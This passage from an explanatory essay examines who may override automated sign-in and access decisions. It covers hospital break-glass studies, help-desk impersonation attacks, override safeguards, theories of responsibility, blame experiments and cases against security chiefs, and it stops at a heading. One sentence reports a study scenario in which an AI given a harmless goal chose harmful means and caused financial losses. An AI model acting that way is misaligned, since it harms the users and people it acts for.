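The chief executive can reverse a shutdown of the sign-in service over the CISO's objection, even though she may be under the most pressure to reopen it. One reason to give her that power is that she and the CISO both sign the bank's annual filing to the New York regulator, in which they either certify that the bank materially complied with Part 500 or acknowledge that it did not. However, she cannot restore the service without multi-factor authentication or a substitute that the CISO has approved in writing.

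## Safeguards against misused and mistaken overrides

Deciding who may overrule the software, as the invented bank did, doesn't prevent abuse of that power. An insider can let a friend in, an executive can press an analyst for a favour, and an impostor can talk the help desk into a reset. Some of the best evidence on how people use this kind of power comes from hospitals, where staff have long been able to overrule access controls.

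### Emergency access in hospitals

When in doubt, most safety-critical systems refuse access, but hospitals generally allow it, according to Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), attributes this to two facts: care is often too unpredictable for any set of rules to list in advance everyone who will need a given record, and in a crisis a missing record can do more harm than a loss of privacy.

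In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, but lets them choose the method. Many use break-glass access, which requires a clinician to give a reason and accept that someone may review the access later. HIPAA separately requires hospitals to record activity in their systems and review those records regularly.

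*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian system in which staff started with basic permissions and could extend them temporarily by giving a reason. In one month, 43% of the 12,258 users did this more than 295,000 times, an average of about 56 times each, and opened the records of about 54% of the 99,352 patients. The system also had a separate function for real emergencies, for which Hystad gives a figure of only 67, probably a count of patients.

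Rostad and Edsberg concluded that these uses were too frequent and widespread to be exceptions. They also considered auditing the log for misuse infeasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were uninformative. At six minutes per entry, reviewing one month of entries would take 29,500 hours, or more than 180 people working 160 hours each.

Norwegian hospitals later moved towards a model that opens a record when a treatment decision, such as a referral, creates a need for it. Hystad examined one hospital trust after this change. In August and September 2013, its staff still used exceptions 33,577 times, of which only 180 were emergency access. The most common reason was internal control and quality assurance, with 10,031 uses. Secretaries averaged about 20 uses each, and senior doctors fewer than eight. Use per head was far lower than in the earlier study, but the hospitals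 and software were different, so the new model may not explain the difference. The trust's logs were still too long for systematic follow-up.

A small number of overrides doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews them. Emergency access to Australia's national health record system rose from 80 uses in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, according to EFA, a digital rights group. At six minutes each, someone could have reviewed all 205 in about 20 hours. Yet the national auditor, ANAO, found in *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) that the agency in charge lacked sufficient assurance about emergency access, according to GovTech Review's *My Health Record expansion "largely effective"*. The privacy regulator, OAIC, later assessed 300 clinics and pharmacies and found gaps in their knowledge of when they could use emergency access, according to its *Top privacy tips for healthcare providers*.

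### How an exception becomes routine

Overrides usually become routine because the normal rules don't allow for some ordinary task. Staff override the block to get their work done, nothing bad happens, and after a few weeks they click through the warning without reading it and enter stock reasons. Reviewers can then no longer tell snooping from legitimate work, so they stop looking, and nobody notices that the rule needs fixing.

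Portuguese law restricts genetic reports to a defined group of specialists. In May 2009, a hospital in Porto began to warn anyone else who tried to open one and ask them for a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) found that between then and the end of 2012, people outside the group tried to open a report 5,608 times. They went ahead 3,071 times and gave up 2,537 times.

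The warning clearly stopped some people, though we can't tell from the logs how many of them were snooping and how many needed the report. But people outside the group made 84% of all completed accesses, the same share as before. The three heaviest users each gave the same reason almost every time. One claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides. Another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times, and the third typed that he or she had requested the test 124 times out of 126. All three may have been telling the truth, in which case the hospital should have added them to the group.

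Røstad and Edsberg found the informative reasons in their log useful for this kind of repair. Hystad lists six new categories that Røstad proposed for normal events the rules had missed, including referrals, requests from relatives, and patients who were physically on the ward but not correctly registered in the administrative system.

Identity teams can make the same mistake. If a sign-in policy blocks everyone with a new laptop, the help desk may reset 300 accounts a day for honest people, and an impostor only has to sound like them to get a reset too.

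### Impostors at the help desk

A hospital normally knows which employee used emergency access and has to determine only whether she was entitled to it, but a help desk doesn't know who is calling. If it mistakes an impostor for the account holder, the log will contain the account holder's name.

In September 2023, attackers disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos. Press reports said they had impersonated an employee in a call to the help desk, although MGM's October filing to investors did not describe how they got in. The company estimated that the attack caused about $100 million in lost earnings and less than $10 million in one-off costs. It later agreed to pay $45 million to settle customers' claims over this attack and a 2019 data breach.

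The British retailer Marks and Spencer suspended online orders for weeks after a cyberattack in April 2025. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used impersonation and that a third party was involved. Tata Consultancy Services, which ran the retailer's help desk, said the attackers had not compromised its own systems or users. Marks and Spencer first estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and savings, and later received £100 million from insurers.

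In July 2025, the household products company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff reset credentials for a caller without checking who he was, and claims about $380 million in damages. Cognizant disputes this, saying that Clorox hired it for a narrow help desk service, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

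These sums are the cost of whole attacks, and a single bad reset need not cost as much. An intruder with one employee's password does hundreds of millions in damage only if other controls also fail. But the cases show why a company shouldn't treat resets as clerical work, even if it has outsourced them.

### What each safeguard does

**Two-person approval** mainly guards against a corrupt or pressured insider, who has to persuade a colleague. It helps against impostors only if the second person checks independently. Suppose an impostor can fool any approver one time in five. Two approvers who check separately will both be fooled one time in 25, but if the second relies on the first, the odds are still one in five. The main drawback is staff time. A five-minute second check on 300 resets a day adds 25 hours of work, so a company might require it only for accounts that can move money, change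 other people's access or reach sensitive files.

**An independent call-back** is meant to stop impostors. The analyst should end the call and ring a number that was in the personnel file before the request, not one that the caller supplied or that somebody changed recently. The call-back locks out an honest traveller whose phone is missing, and may let in the thief who has it. It also doesn't guard against a dishonest analyst, who can record a call she never made, unless a reviewer compares her note with the phone records.

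**Time limits** stop temporary exceptions from becoming permanent and shorten the time in which a mistake can do damage. Emergency access to an Australian health record lasts at most five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. At Hystad's hospital trust the default was one day, and a panel of users listed this default among their main difficulties, although they could have chosen a longer period. A limit does little to stop an attacker who needs only 20 minutes. It also has to end open sessions, or the attacker may keep working after the access has nominally expired.

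**Narrow scope** limits what someone can do with the access an override grants. The help desk might restore an employee's calendar and email but not her power to approve payments or register a new phone. In medicine, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes limiting an emergency override to the smallest set of records relevant to the patient's apparent condition. But a person or software has to predict which records are relevant. If the software infers a heart attack when the patient is having an allergic reaction, it may withhold the record the doctor needs.

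**Recorded reasons** discourage casual misuse and give reviewers something to check. Judging from the Porto logs, a drop-down list or a compulsory text box is probably not enough. A better record for a reset would state which number the analyst called, who answered and what evidence the analyst saw. The analyst should not be able to edit it afterwards, which is one use for the tamper-evident records that Kang and colleagues recommend. Recording can also deter people from doing necessary work. In a survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of 395 health workers said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. Similarly, an analyst who fears the log may leave an honest person locked out.

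**Alerts to a second team**, such as the fraud desk, help people notice a bad override sooner. The account's owner should also get an alert, through a contact address that the override did not change, because she knows whether she asked for a reset. But people can only attend to so many alerts. Norwegian health-sector guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, tells hospitals to follow up each self-granted emergency access as a nonconformity. At Hystad's trust that would have meant about three cases a day, whereas alerting on every exception would have produced 550 alerts a day, which staff would soon have ignored.

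**Later sampling** can catch misuse that looked ordinary at the time, but a small random sample misses a lot. If ten of a month's 1,000 overrides are improper and a reviewer checks 50 at random, she has only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten. Software can improve her chances by narrowing the search. In an Oslo pilot that Hystad describes, software scored about 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and 29 of these went to clinical managers. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes the opposite approach, in which software sets aside the accesses it can explain and people review only the rest. That could help at a hospital system like the University of Michigan's, which collected over four million log records in a week. Some overrides should still be checked at random, since an insider may learn what the software treats as normal.

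**A ban on overriding decisions in one's own case** prevents the simplest abuse. It should also cover requests from the approver's relatives, close colleagues, and anyone who controls the approver's pay or promotion. An analyst cannot easily refuse the executive who runs her department, so his request should go to someone outside his reporting line. On a small night shift, that may mean paying another person to be on call. The ban cannot apply to hospital emergency access, where the clinician who wants the record overrides the block. Hospitals depend on later review instead, so failing to do that review is more serious there.

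### An executive's request at 11.30 p.m.

Suppose a man calls the help desk at 11.30 on a Sunday night and says he is the chief financial officer. The software has blocked his account, his phone is broken, and he has to sign a contract by midnight. He wants to get a new password and register a new phone, and he tells the analyst that she will regret it if the deal fails.

His account can approve payments, so company policy doesn't let the analyst restore it alone. She ends the call and rings the number in the personnel file. Nobody answers. His phone may be broken, or he may be asleep and the caller may be an impostor.

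At 11.36 she calls the deputy CISO, who is on duty that night and does not report to the finance chief. The deputy finds his hotel in the company's travel bookings, looks up its number separately and asks for his room. What happens next depends on who picks up:

- If the finance chief answers and confirms the request, the deputy asks him about a recent meeting they both attended. She and the analyst then restore his access to the contract system for two hours, without payment rights. He can register a new phone at the office in the morning.
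- If he answers and says he never called, the deputy keeps the block, starts an investigation and warns the rest of the help desk, because the impostor may try another analyst.
- If nobody answers, the block stays. The deputy asks the company's lawyer to find another authorised signatory or request an extension.

In the first case, the finance chief could be back at work by about 11.45. An alert goes to the fraud desk and his usual email address, and the analyst records both calls. The next day, someone outside the identity team compares her record with the phone logs and checks that his access expired.

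The third case is uncomfortable because the caller may be genuine. Suppose a missed deadline would cost $50,000 and a takeover of this account $5 million. Under the expected-cost rule, the deputy should restore full access only if the chance of an impostor is below about 1%. After an unanswered call-back and a threat, she can't honestly put the chance that low. Using another signatory also avoids most of the $50,000 loss without restoring access, and a help desk should look for that kind of solution before considering a reset.

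The threat would work better on an analyst who thought the decision was hers. If the executives have approved the procedure in advance and agreed that it applies to them too, she can tell the caller that she has no authority to make an exception. The executives also need to support her refusal if a real executive later complains about it.

### When the checks take too long

Eight safeguards could delay an override until it is too late to help. A doctor with an unconscious patient, for example, can't wait 15 minutes for a call-back.

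Most of the eight safeguards, however, add little or no delay. The system can apply a time limit, a narrow scope and an alert immediately. A brief record takes a minute, and sampling happens afterwards. The longer delays come from call-backs, second approvals and finding another approver when someone isn't allowed to decide her own case. An organisation should save these for requests where it doesn't know who is asking, or where the access could do great damage before anyone reviewed it.

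The doctor's case is usually different because the hospital knows who she is and can discipline her later if she lied, so it can let her in first and question her afterwards. If the software doubts her identity too, as it did with the borrowed ward computer, a nurse who knows her can provide an independent check in seconds by vouching for her. The caller in the finance chief's case has nobody with him whom the help desk can trust.

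The objection is stronger for everyday work. Ferreira and colleagues note that health workers often get round security rules to do their jobs. If a reset takes an hour, employees may start to share passwords, and the company then loses control of access without any override appearing in its records. The company should measure how long honest users wait and how many give up, as well as how many impostors it catches. If waits are long because one faulty policy keeps blocking the same people, it should fix the policy.

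Some people will still wait too long. If an employee's phone is stolen while she is alone abroad and her colleagues are all asleep, she may have no quick way to prove who she is. Her employer could have given her a spare security key before she left, or recorded a second contact who could vouch for her. If it did neither, she will probably have to wait until morning.

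## Who is responsible when an override is made or withheld

An employee locked out of her account until morning may reasonably ask whose fault that is. "Responsible" can mean at least five things here, and different people are often responsible in different senses.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a thief phones an insurer's help desk and poses as a customer whose account the software has blocked. The analyst asks for a date of birth, as his instructions require, and lifts the block. The thief then cashes in the customer's policy. The head of customer service wrote the instructions, although her staff had warned her that birth dates are easy to find. The CISO reports to the board on sign-in security but doesn't run the help desk, and only the chief operating officer can order customer service to change its procedures.

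| Kind | What it means | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the outcome | The analyst, among others |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame or praise for it | The head of customer service, who ignored the warning |
| Accountability | Having to explain and answer for it to someone who can impose consequences | The CISO, before the board |
| Authority | Having the recognised power to make a decision that others must carry out | The chief operating officer |
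| Liability | Legal exposure to penalties or damages | The insurer, which will probably have to repay the customer |

The thief deserves more blame than anyone at the insurer, but he is unlikely to be around to answer for it. The analyst might also deserve some blame if he heard the caller hesitate over the date.

The CISO has to answer for a procedure she could not change. SC World's *The CISO Accountability Gap Is the Wrong Frame*, a trade press article, calls accountability without authority "exposure". It argues that the usual remedy of giving the CISO more power misses the problem, because product owners, developers and procurement committees make many of the decisions that determine how secure a company is. Holding the CISO accountable for all of them shields everyone else. The article proposes a named owner for each important decision. If the owner refuses to act or misses a deadline,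 the decision passes to the holder of a named senior role, who then answers for the result. The CISO would own exceptions to security policy, and a risk committee would formally accept any remaining risk. The article offers no evidence that companies organised this way do better, but at the insurer this arrangement would at least make the head of customer service answer to the board.

### Four outcomes of a block

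When the software blocks someone, a leader can lift the block or leave it, and the software can be right or wrong. The last column of this table is a generalisation from cases like Manjang's and the help desk attacks, because no study seems to have measured blame for identity decisions.

| What happened | Who suffers | What evidence remains | Who tends to get the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override made, machine right | The account's owner and the organisation | A log entry with the approver's name, and usually an investigation | The person who lifted the block |
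| Override made, machine wrong | Nobody, apart from the delay | The same kind of log entry, with little to prove that the decision was good | Nobody, though few people give credit either |
| Override withheld, machine right | Nobody except the impostor | A failed sign-in | Nobody |
| Override withheld, machine wrong | The person locked out | A failed sign-in, and perhaps a complaint | The software, the user herself or nobody |

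A withheld override leaves much the same record whether it was right or wrong, so someone has to contact the user to find out. When an override wrongly admits a thief, money goes missing, the customer is angry, and investigators can use the log to find who approved it and when. The harm from lockouts is also spread across more users. In the earlier example, 500 wrongful blocks at $2,000 each cost the company $1 million, but no single block would justify an inquiry, and users who gave up may never have complained.

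This favours leaving blocks in place, even if the leader is not especially afraid of blame. If her superiors trace every breach to her but only one wrongful lockout in ten, she answers for only a tenth of the harm lockouts do. That would make her as overcautious as the CISO in the earlier example who treated a breach as ten times as harmful as it was. The company could correct some of this by following up a sample of the blocks it upheld and reporting the working hours lost to them next to its fraud losses.

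When the software wrongly lets a session through, withholding an override does the more visible damage. But the log then has no approver's name, so investigators will ask who saw the alert and did nothing.

### Does the power to override make a leader answerable?

A board might reason as follows after a breach:

1. A person answers for an outcome that she could have prevented.
2. A leader with the power to override could have prevented this one.
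3. The leader therefore answers for it.

The claim about prevention is too broad. If 40 administrators at a company can dismiss a user's risk, any of them could have unblocked the employee in her hotel. But most were asleep or had never heard of her, so it would be absurd to hold all 40 responsible for her lost day.

Knowledge, ability and duty together single out the analyst on duty. He knew about the block, or would have known if he had read his queue. He could lift it without breaking a rule or neglecting something more urgent, and doing so was his job. An administrator who came across the block by chance had the knowledge and the ability but not the duty, though he should probably have told someone. A better version of the premise is that a person answers for harm they failed to prevent if they knew or should have known about it, could reasonably have prevented it, and had a duty to do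 so.

The claim about the leader's power also needs refining, because formal authority does not guarantee that she could have acted. Suppose a colleague had sent the alert to a disused mailbox, so it never reached her. She could not have prevented the breach that night, but if testing the alerts was her job and she never did it, she is responsible for that omission.

If the alert did arrive but she had only 30 seconds, she could revoke an agent's access or hold a payment, but she would hardly have time to open the evidence. Judging her by whether she guessed right would be unfair. She can still answer for whether she had chosen in advance a default that is easy to undo, and whoever designed the process answers for the 30-second limit.

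In another case, she blocks an account and the chief executive orders her to restore it. He is responsible for what follows because he made the decision. She is still responsible for describing the risk to him honestly and recording her objection. If he relied on a bad estimate from her, she is also partly responsible for the outcome.

Lastly, the vendor may be the only party able to suspend the service. The leader then answers for how quickly she called the vendor and whether she had prepared a fallback. The people who signed a contract without the right to suspend the service answer for that omission, and she may have been one of them.

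In each of these cases, the leader is less responsible for the immediate outcome than the board's argument implies, and more responsible for the preparation. But this assumes that someone made a bad decision earlier, which may not be true.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. He starts from the ordinary practice of holding the operator responsible if a machine works as specified and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do.

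A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with estimates of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. According to Matthias, neither had enough control to deserve the blame.

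Sign-in software can also make it hard to assign responsibility. Microsoft's detection of unfamiliar sign-ins learns each employee's habits after the customer turns it on. If it flags an employee's sign-in from a hotel, nobody at Microsoft or the employer decided to distrust that hotel.

Matthias doubts that an override can generally close the gap by returning control to a person, because some machines have more information than their supervisors or act too fast for them. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and points out that anyone who could supply an expert to check each diagnosis would not need the program. The company that would have to hire 2,500 people to check its sign-ins is in a similar position.

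The best reply is that a learning system's error rate is often predictable even when its individual errors are not. Matthias rejects this, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. His argument seems to hold for a single error, but not for the policy that produced it. The leader in the earlier example could not know which sign-ins the software would wrongly block, but she could know to expect about 500 in every 100,000. She could also offer call-backs, so she can answer for her choice about whether to do so.

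In Matthias's example of a cancer-detection program, the designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, which cause distress and expense but are less dangerous than missed tumours. He thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, because society has chosen to accept the risk. In a company, though, a few identifiable people accept the risk on behalf of everyone the software might lock out.

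A responsibility gap remains for errors of a kind nobody could have foreseen. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost, for example through insurance. An organisation could likewise compensate people it has wrongly locked out, without first establishing who was at fault.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent gaps in responsibility through design. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant their account to apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

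Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies did not meet this requirement, because it was detecting snow in the background. It was usually right, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A sign-in check that treats a familiar laptop as proof of identity has a similar fault, which the man who spied on his wife's bank account could exploit.

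Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though they all mean well. Identity software can divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way. The vendor's engineers may know how often a "medium" rating is wrong but regard the policy as the customer's business, while the CISO accepts responsibility for a score she cannot explain.

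They also discuss an airline pilot who can overrule a collision-avoidance system that can steer the plane out of danger. Following earlier work by van den Hoven, they argue that the pilot should check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the system will let him do his duty. If he skips the check and then can't avoid a collision, he may be responsible because of the earlier failure, much as a drunk driver is responsible for having chosen to drink. If he did check, and reasonably relied on mechanics and designers who had been careless, they may be responsible. Designers must in turn make such checks possible. For a security leader, the equivalent is to test before an incident whether alerts arrive and whether the vendor answers the phone.

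On this account, an override is not enough for control, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. An override isn't always necessary either, since a rule that closes accounts on each employee's leaving date could be under meaningful control even if nobody approves each closure, provided that someone understands how the rule fails and accepts responsibility for it.

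The tracing condition may be too demanding for one person to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders can currently meet it, because they would need to know so much about each weapon. A CISO with dozens of vendor products may have the same problem. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework so that designers can apply it more easily.

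The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. If managers use an insider-risk score to silence the engineer with the 40 files, the software may respond perfectly to the managers' reasons. The account helps identify who should answer for her lockout, but it doesn't show that the lockout was wrong.

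### Moral crumple zones

Blame for an accident often falls on the person nearest to it, regardless of who should answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation rather than a driver.

One of her cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators overrode an automatic safety system. Maintenance workers had accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and let water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

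In the table's terms, the operators overrode the machine when it was right, and they got the blame. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the pipe that the workers were trying to clear, and had kept the reactor running. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that many accounts looked no further than their mistakes.

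The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when people get control back with little time to use it. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning made things worse because it fell silent when the wing's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, then sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

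Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of the fault except their patients' pain, and the public heard about it only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, and that it matters how much the operator could see. A help desk analyst who reset a password the day before a breach made the news would be an obvious candidate for blame.

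Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often people take blame that belongs elsewhere. She also deals with public perceptions, mainly in America, and not with legal liability. The idea fits a CISO awkwardly, because after a single breach the CISO could resemble both the plant managers and the operator. The CISO resembles the managers to the analyst, whose information and time the CISO controls, but looks more like the operator to a board that refused to pay for better tools.

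### Experiments on blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) provides experimental support for Elish's worry. When a team's decision had a bad moral outcome, observers held a human more responsible if her teammate was an AI rather than another person.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) makes a different comparison, so its first study only seems to contradict the other paper. That study asked 50 people about a case in which a user gave an AI a harmless goal and the AI chose harmful means, causing financial losses. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. A security leader could get less blame than her software and still get more than she would have for the same mistake alongside a human colleague.

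Ratings of responsibility may not predict punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI when someone followed the advice. Yet they did not punish the person any less for following a human's advice than an AI's.

The experiment closest to an override comes from medicine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described to participants a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

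When the AI recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults rated doctors who accepted the recommendation 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. A sample of 248 German physicians, the kind of people who advise German courts, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors received about the same rating whether they accepted or rejected it.

A block under an approved company policy resembles standard advice. A leader who wrongly lifts it has gone against both the software and normal practice, so observers would probably judge her more harshly than a leader who wrongly left it in place. Besides the difficulty of tracing lockouts, this puts pressure on leaders to leave blocks alone. This pressure may be weaker if the software does something unusual, such as locking out a whole department.

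The comparison has limits. The patient came to harm in every version, whereas many wrongful lockouts never reach anyone who could judge them. Even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale, so participants did not generally think rejecting the advice was unreasonable. Such ratings also measure perceptions, not legal liability. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* notes the same limit in its own study of people who confirm an AI's recommendation.

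People who oversee a machine also judge themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Software had greyed out the options it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. In the last round, every option led to a crash.

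Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six options. Participants with one option didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility was assigned to no one, much as Matthias would expect.

They could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against using such choices to make oversight look real. An analyst also has a pseudo-choice if her screen offers "uphold" and "override" but her manager questions every override. The participants were inexperienced and nothing real was at stake, so professionals might feel more responsible. The experiment measured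 how responsible participants felt, which is different from how responsible they were.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that laws and official guidance can produce pseudo-oversight on a large scale. He examined 41 policy documents and concluded that most evidence suggests people cannot do the supervising these policies require. A requirement for human oversight can therefore reassure the public about software that an agency should not be using. It also shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the software to the staff who work with it.

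Agencies can then promote an algorithm as reliable while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, the service described the result as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken face match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and noted that the detective and his commanding officer had since faced discipline. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the investigators partly responsible, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

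He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval. A company's board could ask for something similar before approving a sign-in system that depends on overrides. For example, it could have the CISO plant some errors and report how many the reviewers caught.

Green also argues that if policymakers would trust an algorithm only with a significant number of overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This is too strong for identity decisions, where how often the software is wrong matters less than what happens to people before someone corrects it. In the earlier sign-in example, more than 96% of blocks stopped honest users, but the blocks were still worth having because a phone call released most of those users before they had suffered much. The Detroit chief admitted to about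 the same error rate, but the Detroit police arrested a man without an equivalent check.

The evidence on oversight is also less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself notes that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their software's errors. And someone whom a system has locked out needs a person with the power to let them in right away, which prior approval of the system, however careful, does not provide.

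Green's argument is more convincing as an objection to using the override as an excuse for bad software. After a mistaken override, an organisation could investigate the decisions that led to it as well as the reviewer's own. If the company that needed 34 reviewers for 2,000 flagged cases a day had hired only 12, each would have had about two minutes per case instead of six. The report on a reviewer's mistake should then name the executive who approved the staffing.

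## The personal liability of security leaders

A security leader can lose her job over an internal report, and a prosecutor or regulator can also pursue her personally. Three well-known cases against people who ran a company's security or technology involved Joseph Sullivan of Uber, Timothy Brown of the software company SolarWinds and Carlos Abarca of the British bank TSB. The cases were largely about what the men told other people or kept from them, and none concerned overriding an AI decision or failing to override one.

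### Sullivan and the hidden breach

Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating a 2014 data breach. He testified to the agency about how Uber encrypted its data, among other matters. In October 2016 hackers broke in again in a similar way and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

The appeal court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), describes what followed. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. In return they signed a nondisclosure agreement that Sullivan had helped draft, which described the theft as research. Nobody told the FTC. Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the data was encrypted, and a year later he falsely told Uber's new chief executive that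 the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and concealing it. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November. In his petition to the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), Sullivan argued that the jury should have been instructed that it had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding, as two other appeal courts require. The court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), so the conviction stands.

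On appeal, Sullivan argued that the nondisclosure agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. The judges replied that, under the federal computer crime statute, access is either authorised or unauthorised when it happens. By that reasoning, an intrusion remains a crime even if a security leader marks it "confirmed safe" the next morning.

Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges did not decide that question, because Uber had such a duty and they concluded that the jury must have found he caused Uber to breach it. They gave no weight to his argument that he had told Uber's then chief executive.

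### Brown and the website statement

SolarWinds disclosed in December 2020 that attackers had compromised one of its products. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, sued the company and Brown, its CISO, for fraud and internal control failures. According to JD Supra's *SEC v. SolarWinds*, Brown was responsible for the technical accuracy of the company's risk disclosures, and the SEC accused him of spreading misleading information and signing false "sub-certifications". These are internal sign-offs that more senior executives rely on when they sign the public filings.

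In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. He allowed only the claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). He held that, on the facts as the SEC alleged them, the statement's account of passwords and access controls was "materially misleading by a wide margin" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*). He was judging whether the allegations could support a case and had heard no trial evidence.

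The SEC, SolarWinds and Brown told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring these claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the SEC acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the joint filing doesn't address what may have changed since July. No court found Brown liable or cleared him, and the SEC can still sue another CISO on the same theory.

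The surviving claims centred on allegedly inaccurate descriptions of access controls. A leader who makes many overrides could face similar claims. Suppose a company's website says that every employee signs in with two factors, but the CISO has exempted 600 whose phones don't work on the factory floor. The exemption may be sensible, but it makes the website wrong, and the CISO is the person most likely to know that.

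### Abarca and the supplier's letter

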